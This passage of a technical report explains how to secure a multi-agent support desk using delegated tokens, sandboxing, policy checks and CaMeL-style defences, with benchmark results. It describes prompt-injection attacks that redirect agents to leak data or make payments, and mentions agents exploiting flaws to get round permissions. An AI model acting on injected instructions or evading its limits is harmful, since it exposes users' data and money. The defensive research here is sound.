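Only the subject token is required, but without an actor token the exchange can only produce impersonation. The response includes the new token and normally its lifetime, which is one minute in one of the specification's examples.

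When an agent exchanges its token for a new one, it should request one audience (the service the token is for) at a time, because the new token covers every requested scope at every requested service. Requesting three scopes at four services produces 12 permissions, even if the task needs only three. The authorisation server should also require the caller to identify itself. Otherwise, a thief could exchange one stolen token for several others.

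The specification doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the company has to set that rule in its authorisation server.

### What the billing agent should inherit

A delegating agent should give another agent only the rights that the user has, that it is allowed to pass on, and that the task needs.

delegate's rights = user's rights ∩ delegating agent's rights ∩ task's needs

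Suppose an employee at the support desk confirms the double charge and asks the orchestrator to have 40 euros refunded on order 1182.

| | Refunds | Viewing charges | Changing addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Up to 100 euros, any order | Any order | Any customer |
| Orchestrator | Up to 500 euros, any order | Any order | None |
| Task | 40 euros, order 1182 | Order 1182 | None |
| Billing agent receives | 40 euros, order 1182 | Order 1182 | None |

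The orchestrator's higher limit doesn't raise the employee's, so an employee can't use the orchestrator to make a 300-euro refund. This avoids the mistake of the agent that looked up everyone's salary for an employee who had no access to that data. The orchestrator doesn't need to be able to make refunds itself, because the authorisation server can allow it to pass on the right but not use it.

Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". Each agent that passes the right on can only narrow it. That is why a compromised sub-agent with a narrow token could reach so few actions in Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation.

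The rule is weak if the orchestrator's model describes the task, because a prompt injection in a ticket can make the model request a refund on a different order, and any amount up to 100 euros passes the other two tests. The rule then limits the damage from a hijacked billing agent but not from a hijacked orchestrator. It's safer for ordinary code to take the order number and amount from the screen where the employee approved the refund.

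When an employee must approve each refund, the requests become tiring, and people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attackers sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. As a possible remedy, it points to "flight plans", in which a user agrees to a planned set of actions.

### Forty euros on order 1182

With token exchange, the refund could work like this:

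1. At 14:00, the employee approves the refund. The desk's software sends the order number and amount to the authorisation server.
2. The authorisation server checks the employee's and the orchestrator's rights, then issues the orchestrator a handover token. The token's audience is the authorisation server itself, so nobody can use it to make a refund. A field called `may_act` names the billing agent as the one allowed to take over.
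3. The orchestrator sends the handover token to the billing agent along with its message.
4. The billing agent presents the handover token as the subject token and its own workload identity as the actor token. The authorisation server compares the identity with `may_act` and issues a token for the billing tool server.
5. The billing agent calls the tool server, which checks the token against the request. If they match, it makes the refund with the payments company's key, which it can get from the broker.

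Before paying, the billing agent might ask the ticket reader to check that the two charges on the order are duplicates. The ticket reader normally has no access to payment data, so the billing agent passes on part of its own grant through a second exchange. The two tokens would contain the following fields, with times written in readable form.

| Field | What it records | Billing agent's token | Ticket reader's token |
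|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The person whose authority it is | employee-27 | employee-27 |
| `act` | The agent using the token, then earlier agents | billing-agent, orchestrator | ticket-reader, billing-agent, orchestrator |
| `aud` | The server that should accept it | billing-tools | billing-tools |
| `scope` | The kinds of action | view charges, make refunds | view charges |
| `authorization_details` | The exact task | order 1182, refund of 40 euros | order 1182 |
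| `exp` | When it expires | 14:05 | 14:02 |
| `cnf` | The key its user must hold | billing agent's key | ticket reader's key |
| `jti` | A unique number | 5001 | 5002 |

If someone hijacks the ticket reader during those two minutes, they can use this token to view the charges on one order, but not to send money.

Standard scopes can specify only kinds of action. A scope is a plain string whose meaning the service defines in advance, so the company would need a new scope for every combination of order and amount. According to NIST, concern about such coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that supplies the `authorization_details` field. This field holds structured data, so it can list the order, amount and currency separately. The tool server needs code that compares these values with the request, because if it reads only the scope, it will allow a refund of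 any size on any order.

Even the detailed token doesn't limit the billing agent to one refund. A hijacked agent that repeated the request every second for five minutes would request 300 refunds of 40 euros each, or 12,000 euros in total. The payments company might refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but the tool server shouldn't depend on that. The server can record the token's unique number when it makes the refund and reject any later request with the same number.

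The `act` field, which records the chain of agents, is more useful to investigators than to the tool server. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, a server may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the agent currently using it. Earlier agents are listed for information. So if the company no longer trusts the orchestrator earlier in the chain, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, because the tool server isn't supposed to reject the token for that reason.

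An exchange also leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link to the new one. If the company cancels the employee's token at 14:01, the billing agent's token may keep working until 14:05, unless the company has built a way to cancel both.

### Tokens that need a matching key

Without the `cnf` field, the billing agent's token would be an ordinary bearer token, usable by anyone who copied it. A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a matching private key. The IETF's RFC 9449 describes one common method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

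1. The billing agent's program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` field.
3. For each call to the tool server, the program signs a new statement that contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
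4. The tool server checks the signature, compares the key with the one in the token, and rejects statements that are too old. It can also reject a statement it has already seen.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the next signature. Requiring that signature could have stopped the attackers who stole Drift's tokens from using them on their own machines, if the private keys had been stored where the attackers couldn't reach them. A key saved in the same folder as the token gives little protection. The tool server also has to enforce the check, because a server that ignores the `cnf` field will accept the token from anyone.

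NIST writes that DPoP can reduce the danger in many cases of token theft. But an attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal the key, because the agent's program signs whatever request the model makes, and the tool server receives a valid signature from the right agent. The token's 40-euro cap and order number then limit the loss.

DPoP doesn't protect the contents of a request either. Its signature covers the address but not the amount in the body, so a malicious proxy that can read the traffic could change 40 euros to 400. The tool server would still reject the change if it compared the amount with `authorization_details`.

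### Can an agent narrow a token by itself?

Token exchange sends every handover through a central server. Some tokens instead let any holder add restrictions offline. The best-known design is the macaroon, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the billing tool server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier "refunds". The server and later the agents build it up like this:

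- s₀ = HMAC(K, "refunds")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order 1182 only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most 40 euros")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 14:05")

Each code is the key for the next one. The orchestrator, which received s₀, can add all three restrictions without contacting anyone. It gives the billing agent the identifier, the list of restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. The tool server has K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request meets every restriction.

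The billing agent can add a fourth restriction before it passes the macaroon on. To remove the time limit, it would need s₂, which it can't calculate from s₃.

| | Central token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on authority | Needs a call to the authorisation server | Needs no network connection |
| Who ensures that it narrows | The authorisation server's policy | The agent, which has to add the restrictions |
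| Record of each handover | In the server's log | None, unless the agents keep one |
| Who can check it | Any service with the authorisation server's public key | Only services with the secret key K |
| If the central server fails | No new handovers | Agents can continue |

Macaroons prevent anyone from loosening their restrictions but don't require anyone to add new ones. A hijacked orchestrator could pass on a macaroon unchanged, and a faulty one could leave out the limit on the amount. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token, although a restriction can require its user to hold a certain key. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so services can check a token without a shared secret.

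Central exchange is the better choice for the support desk because the desk has only four agents, its refunds involve money, and the company will want a log and a chance to refuse requests. Offline narrowing makes more sense for an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived helpers, especially if the same service issues and checks the tokens. A company could also combine the two by using a central exchange to issue the first token and letting agents narrow it from there.

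### Where the standards stand

By late 2026, most of the parts in this example had published specifications, but there was no agreed way to combine them for agents. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* lists several separate efforts, and the most technically ambitious of them, a research framework from May 2025, is not yet an industry standard.

Two proposals at the IETF address gaps in token exchange. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way for different kinds of token to represent an agent acting for a person. The proposal separates three things that programs often treat as the same: the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the agent carrying it out. It also adds a field that records what kind of entity each one is, so a service could apply different rules to an agent than to a person.

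Token exchange can record a longer chain, in which the orchestrator passes authority to the billing agent and the billing agent passes it to the ticket reader, but it has no common rules for preserving or verifying that record across different companies' systems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six options for doing so, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see.

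Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, not IETF standards. McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed, and the other expires on 17 December. NIST also lists several unfinished specifications, including Transaction Tokens, which carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of services and help ensure that its scope narrows.

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for advice on a possible demonstration project. The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). That notice, for a talk on 10 November, still describes the project as planned. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity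 Management Systems* (2026) set out principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

Industry groups have moved faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. But passing authority along a chain of agents remains the least settled part. WorkOS, which sells login software, says NIST has left this question open and advises companies that depend on long chains to expect to do pioneering work.

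### The objections

Each handover needs at least one call to the authorisation server, which slows agents down. If a call takes 50 milliseconds and a chain has three handovers with two calls each, the delay is 3 × 2 × 50 = 300 milliseconds, which is small beside model calls that take seconds. The delay matters more for an agent that starts hundreds of helpers one after another. Reusing tokens would reduce the number of calls, but a token that covers several tasks has to grant broader authority and last longer. An outage is a bigger worry than the delay, because no agent can hand over a task while the authorisation server is down.

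Many providers accept only static keys, which is a harder problem. If the payments company is one of them, it doesn't receive the employee's identity, the chain of agents or the 40-euro limit. The company's own tool server enforces these restrictions, then sends the request with a key that may permit any refund. The token's limits therefore don't restrict an attacker who gets past the tool server or steals the payments key from the broker.

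NIST points out that a consumer business can struggle to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be linked to their users, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

Permissions don't capture intent, and better tokens can't fully fix this. `authorization_details` can specify an order and an amount, but not that the customer must really have paid twice. If a forged complaint deceived the employee, the token would authorize a wrong refund even though every field was correct.

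Many tasks are also harder to describe than a refund. When the engineering agent investigates a crash, nobody knows in advance which files it will need. The company can grant access to the whole repository, or make the agent request each file and accept more delays and approvals. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from access systems that are "still maturing". NIST warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may look for a way around them, by exploiting a flaw or using a forgotten credential, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

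## How should agents be isolated and their actions checked?

A narrow token doesn't stop code in an agent's runtime from searching for other credentials or attacking nearby programs. The support desk therefore has to limit what a hijacked agent can reach. It also has to check what each agent does with its legitimate access, because an agent can use a valid token to refund the wrong person.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

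Some agents run code that a model has just written, so the boundary around them must be able to contain a hostile program. Boundaries differ mainly in how much software the agent shares with other programs on the same machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections.

| Boundary | What separates the agent from its neighbours | What they still share | Cost |
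|---|---|---|---|
| Process with its own operating-system user | Separate memory and file permissions | The kernel, the network and any file open to all users | Almost none |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | Low |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | The physical machine and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines | More memory and a slower start |

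Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container and reach all the others. If the program runs in a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker only the virtual machine's own kernel. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which usually gives a hostile program much less to attack than a kernel does.

Careless settings can undo any of these boundaries even if the kernel has no flaws, for example by giving a container access to the developer's home directory.

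The engineering agent runs generated code all day, so it should run in a virtual machine. The ticket reader is the most likely target, so it should too if it can run scripts. The billing agent needs only a few fixed calls to its tool server, so the company can remove its command line and run the agent in a container on another machine.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An administrator who tires of this may give the sandbox more access than the task requires.

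### Why the ticket reader can't live with the billing agent

Suppose the desk already has a broker and narrow tokens, but the ticket reader and the billing agent share a container and an operating-system user. A malicious ticket leads the ticket reader to run a script. The script won't find the payments key, which the broker holds, but it may be able to read the private key that the billing agent uses to sign its requests. It can also request an identity from the identity service, which may issue the billing agent's because both agents run as the same user.

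The attacker can then act as the billing agent, and the broker will add the payments key to the attacker's requests. Even without the signing key, the script could change the billing agent's program and wait for the next refund.

With separate runtimes, the script can only send the billing agent a message. That message may still mislead the billing agent's model, but any refund has to pass the checks on that agent's actions.

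### Closing the network

A hijacked agent usually needs a connection to the attacker to deliver what it has stolen. Egress control limits the destinations it can contact. The safest default is to block every destination except those the agent needs. At the support desk, the broker and the model gateway contact outside companies on the agents' behalf. If the company also keeps its own copy of the software packages that the engineering agent installs, none of the four agents needs direct access to the public internet.

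The firewall has to be outside the agent's runtime, since code with administrator rights inside a container may be able to change the container's firewall rules. The company must also restrict name lookups. To find a website's address, a program sends the site's name to a lookup server, and the request eventually reaches a server that the site's owner controls. An attacker who owns a site can receive a secret hidden in the name, so the desk's lookup server should forward requests only for permitted names.

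The firewall should block the cloud metadata service too. Amazon's newer version of that service requires a program to request a session token before using it. This helps when an attacker can only trick a server into fetching an address, but code running on the machine can usually request the token itself. An agent that needs cloud access should get its own identity with narrow permissions instead of using the machine's.

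### The rule for a 40-euro refund

None of this stops a hijacked billing agent from calling its ordinary refund tool. To prevent that, the company needs a policy check, a program that examines each call and forwards it only if a rule permits it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) puts such a check between the agent and its tools. Ordinary code makes the decision, so persuasive text in a ticket has no effect on it.

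For the refund that an employee approved on order 1182, the check would require all of the following.

| Field | Condition | Where the check gets the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Is the billing agent | The caller's workload identity |
| Customer | Placed the order, and gets the money back by the original payment method | Order records |
| Order | Is 1182 | The employee's approval, recorded in the token |
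| Amount | Is above 0, at most 40 euros, and at most what the customer paid minus earlier refunds | The token and the payment records |
| Daily limit | Today's refunds plus this one come to at most 500 euros | The check's own ledger |

If any value is missing, the check refuses the refund. The third column matters as much as the second, because if the check took the customer's name from the agent's message, a hijacked agent could supply whatever name made the rule pass.

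The daily limit needs the most care because it depends on earlier calls. Suppose today's refunds total 450 euros and two 40-euro requests arrive at the same moment. Checked separately, each would bring the total to 490 euros, so both would pass and the total would reach 530. The check must therefore reserve the amount in its ledger before it forwards a request. *AGATE* (2026) generalises this with authorisations that an action uses up and a ledger that links each action to earlier ones.

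With this limit, an attacker who tricks employees into approving false refunds can get at most 12 refunds of 40 euros a day, or 480 euros. If a billing error affected hundreds of customers, the limit would also block legitimate refunds until somebody raised it.

### Rules that miss something

A check can enforce only the rules written into it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents carry out office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. With Google's Gemma as the agent's model, the checks reduced the success rate of attacks on the banking tasks from 46.5% to zero.

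But injected instructions diverted some payments to payees the user already knew. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies checks outside the model to delegation between agents. It traces four of the remaining gaps to the policy's incomplete list of forbidden action combinations. The checks reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

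Combinations of actions are hard to list because each step can be harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this problem. At the support desk, the ticket reader is allowed to look up a customer's address, and the engineering agent is allowed to post a comment on the code-hosting service. A rule that is applied to each call separately permits both, even if the comment contains the address.

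### CaMeL: plan first, read later

The check can catch that leak only if it tracks where the comment's text came from. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "untrusted" or "secret" to data and passes the label on to everything a program derives from that data. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary software in the 1970s. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is the method's best-known use in agents.

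CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In the earlier design, a planning model that sees only the user's request can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. However, an attacker could still corrupt the data passed between steps.

Suppose an employee asks the desk to send a customer the invoice requested in a ticket. With CaMeL, the request would go like this:

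1. The planning model reads the employee's request, but not the ticket, and writes a short program: get the ticket, find the invoice number and email address in it, fetch the invoice, send it.
2. An interpreter, which runs the program line by line, fetches the ticket and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the number and the address. The interpreter stores them as variables, which the planning model never sees.
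4. Both variables inherit the "untrusted" label because they came from the ticket.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the company's rule. If the address matches the customer's record, the invoice goes out. If not, the interpreter asks a person or refuses.

An instruction in the ticket to fetch the full customer list has no effect, because the program has no step that does so. But a false address could send the invoice to the attacker without changing the plan, and only the rule in step 5 prevents this. CaMeL therefore needs good data rules as well as a fixed plan.

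### How many tasks does CaMeL lose?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests by other teams support the claim about stopping attacks, but some found a much larger drop in task performance than the quotation implies.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. It lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, and a few attacks against it succeeded.

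In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its data rules, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are their results with GPT-5.2, counting only the runs that finished.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, data rules off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, data rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
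| Randori, data rules on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The 48 runs cover only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, so the difference between 66.7% and 75% could easily be chance. The fall to 37.5% is larger and has a clear cause. Some tasks ask the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, and a strict rule blocks the payment because the payee's details come from an untrusted file.

The table also shows how much protection the fixed plan provides by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would normally never contain. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system's data rules work well.

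Randori completes more tasks because its plan can endorse a particular value, accepting it despite its label. The planning model must decide which values to endorse before the agent reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

Endorsement also explains the two successful attacks. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one. The support desk avoids this problem by taking the order and the amount from its own records.

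Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program runs a line that changes the variable. If a secret makes the program skip that line, the unchanged value can reveal the secret without carrying the secret's label. A machine-checked proof shows that Randori's interpreter prevents such leaks, provided that developers label the data sources correctly and the plan endorses nothing.

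*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two other ways to track data. Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive parts of a tool call. A system can also compare the text itself, but *AGATE* found that this works poorly when an agent rewrites a value or has a good reason to reuse outside text, as at the desk, where most replies to customers quote the ticket.

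### When a ticket becomes an instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack could still cross from one agent to another when three agents each used CaMeL with its data rules turned off. In the test, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

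The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model read the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the outsider.

The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. At the support desk, the orchestrator could tell the billing agent to check the complaint for a double charge, but the complaint would have to be sent as data.

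Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

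When each agent ran CaMeL separately, every successful attack crossed from one agent to another in this way. But most of the improvement comes from older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no extra protection. The paper warns against relying on that result, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and, in large tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model. The case for multi-CaMeL with current models therefore rests more on its design than on these scores.

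On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two models. Most failures happened because the agent planned before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later needed.

The tests used no data rules, so they don't show whether multi-CaMeL would stop a false refund amount. They also covered only systems where each agent takes requests from one other agent, but the desk's ticket reader takes requests from both the orchestrator and the billing agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think their method could extend to that arrangement but haven't shown it.

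Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that such plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Their version kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, leading the agent to follow a branch of its own plan to a malicious website.

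### Tokens, delays and rules to maintain

Running extra models is expensive and slow. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that information-flow tracking slows agents too much to be practical where quick answers matter. A plain policy check like the refund rule avoids these problems because it only compares a few values.

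Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies. A good start for the support desk is to isolate the agents and write the refund rule, because both take little work and neither needs a new kind of agent. Multi-CaMeL's separation of instructions from data makes sense next for requests that can lead to a payment.

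### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs ask a person when a rule doesn't settle the matter. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, suggests choosing which actions need approval mainly by whether anyone can undo them, and also by how many people they affect, what they cost and whether outsiders will see them. Huang heads a private AI company, and the framework is an argument, not a tested method. At the support desk, it might lead to these rules:

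| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Looking up a charge on the current order | Record it in the log |
| A refund that an employee has approved and that passes the refund rule | No further approval |
| A refund above the employee's 100-euro limit | A supervisor approves |
| Deleting customer records | Two people approve |

Asking users for approval only rarely helps because people stop paying attention when prompts are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

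A more informative test used known dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%), and its rate didn't fall over time.

Anthropic uses these results to justify making its own classifier the default, so an independent test would be valuable. The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The classifier can replace routine prompts, but not the fixed limit on a refund.

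Users in Anthropic's data rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read a plan more carefully, but they may also reject it because they prefer another approach.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't included enough information for them to decide. For example, a prompt may show a command that starts a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

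*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because people also approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. The study recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone.

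A prompt asking someone to approve a refund should show the customer, the order, the amount and where the money will go, all taken from the company's records. If the agent writes the explanation, a hijacked agent can make a false refund look routine.

### What official guidance requires

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an advisory addendum by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. Their companion guide describes controls that system owners "may consider", so a company can choose other measures.

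OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list is also advisory and ranks risks instead of prescribing one architecture. The measures above address several of these risks. Isolation limits the harm from unexpected code execution, and a policy check limits tool misuse. Separating instructions from data addresses goal hijacking and insecure communication between agents. Clearer approval prompts address the risk that people trust an agent too readily.

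The support desk does not have to follow either document unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

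## What limits the damage once a credential has leaked?

Some credentials will leak even from a well-designed system. An employee may paste one into a ticket, or a vendor may lose its whole token store, as Salesloft did. The damage then depends largely on how much an attacker can do before the credential expires or the company cancels it.

### Ten seconds from theft to use

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes honeypots that offered visitors fake settings files. Each file contained a canary credential for AWS, like those in the router tests. Over six days from 29 August 2026, thieves using six machines in Google's cloud stole 53 of these credentials (52 by another count in the same post). They then tried to run one of Amazon's cheapest models on Bedrock.

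According to the post's summary, this happened within ten seconds of each theft, but the text gives only two timings, both ten seconds. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person ran all six machines. AWS refused every model call, so the experiment doesn't show what the thefts would have cost a real victim. But the attacks were too fast to carry out by hand, so some attackers have automated the whole process.

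Other measured times are longer but still leave little time to react. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports six cases in which thieves first used a decoy AWS credential about 30 to 105 seconds after taking it, and a seventh in which they took 37 minutes. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test by Entro, which sells credential security. Entro posted working AWS keys on public sites, and strangers first tried them after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Entro measured from when it posted the keys, so its times include how long strangers took to find them.

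Some attempts to use a leaked key don't come from thieves. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts came from a single company. These experiments are all small, but an organization that cancels keys by hand will probably be too late to prevent the first use.

### What a five-minute token prevents

Suppose an attacker steals a token as soon as the server issues it. The token lasts 300 seconds and the attacker first uses it after 10, which leaves 290 seconds. At five calls a second, the attacker can make 290 × 5 = 1,450 calls, and a single call may be enough to delete a repository or send a refund.

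A short lifetime prevents later use of a stolen credential. CyberDesserts saw one in use at least 17 hours after it had shut down its decoy server. A 300-second token would have expired long before then, and also before the thief who waited 37 minutes tried to use it. But all six faster thieves would have used it before it expired. A 60-second token would have stopped four of those six, though not the thieves in hrbrmstr's experiment, and the agents would need a new token every minute.

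An attacker who still controls the agent, or who has also stolen a refresh token, can get another access token. Even brief access may let an attacker create a more permanent way in. Sysdig describes an intruder who started with AWS credentials from public storage and moved through 19 identities. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock*, the intruder created a new administrator and set up a hidden function that could generate fresh Bedrock credentials. Cancelling the original key would not have removed either. An agent's token therefore shouldn't let it create users or keys. Sender-constraining the token would help more than shortening its lifetime, unless the thief also got the private key.

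### Spending limits and rate limits

Attackers can run up large bills with stolen model keys. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes cases that Google and its security company Mandiant investigated. In one, attackers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. In some cases, the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day.

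The table assumes that an attacker makes five calls a second, starting ten seconds after the theft, and that each call costs 10 cents.

| Limit on the stolen key | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the company cancels it after 24 hours | 431,950 | $43,195 |
| Expires after 300 seconds | 1,450 | $145 |
| Expires after 300 seconds, and allows one call every two seconds | 145 | $14.50 |
| Never expires, but has a $50 daily spending cap | 500 a day | $50 a day |

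The spending cap saves more money here than the five-minute lifetime. But the attacker would reach the cap in 100 seconds, and any agent that shared the key would be unable to use the model for the rest of the day. The support desk should therefore give each agent its own cap at the model gateway.

A spending cap doesn't protect data, because reading customer records costs almost nothing. If each call returns 100 records, 1,450 calls return 145,000. The rate limit in the table would reduce that to 14,500. That is still a serious breach, so the desk should also limit how many records one call can return.

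Many keys have no such limits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent dashboard whose login failed without anyone noticing. An attacker asked an agent for its model key, then used the key for three weeks. That type of key couldn't have a spending limit. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the provider had given METR the credits for free. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, and they received no bill that would have alerted them.

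Unit 42, the incident response team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that many providers don't limit usage by default, and that an attacker with a privileged account can remove billing limits and switch off alerts. In another of Google's cases, the attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts, which would get around a limit on any one of them. The company therefore also needs a limit on the whole account, which no agent should have permission to change. Charges may still exceed a cap, as they did in cases that IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions.

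### Why leaked keys keep working for years

In January 2026, 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). GitGuardian puts the share at 77% for secrets it found in 2025. If the two groups are comparable, owners who cancel a leaked secret at all usually do so within about a year.

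Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* found in August 2026 that 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked. The median age was five years among the working keys whose age Truffle Security could read. The company sells tools for finding secrets and published these figures alongside a product launch. Most of the keys seem to belong to abandoned projects, because the median account with readable costs spent three cents in July. But 768 of them gave full control of a company's AWS account.

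Telling the owner about a leaked key often isn't enough. AWS had already detected and restricted 929 of the users whose keys still worked, 112 of them at least three years earlier. Only 9.5% of the accounts whose budgets Truffle Security could read had a budget alert.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study, found that credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, and that their number fell by only 10% in the first month. These figures measure how long a key is visible, which can differ from how long it works. Copies of the key may also survive elsewhere, such as in forks.

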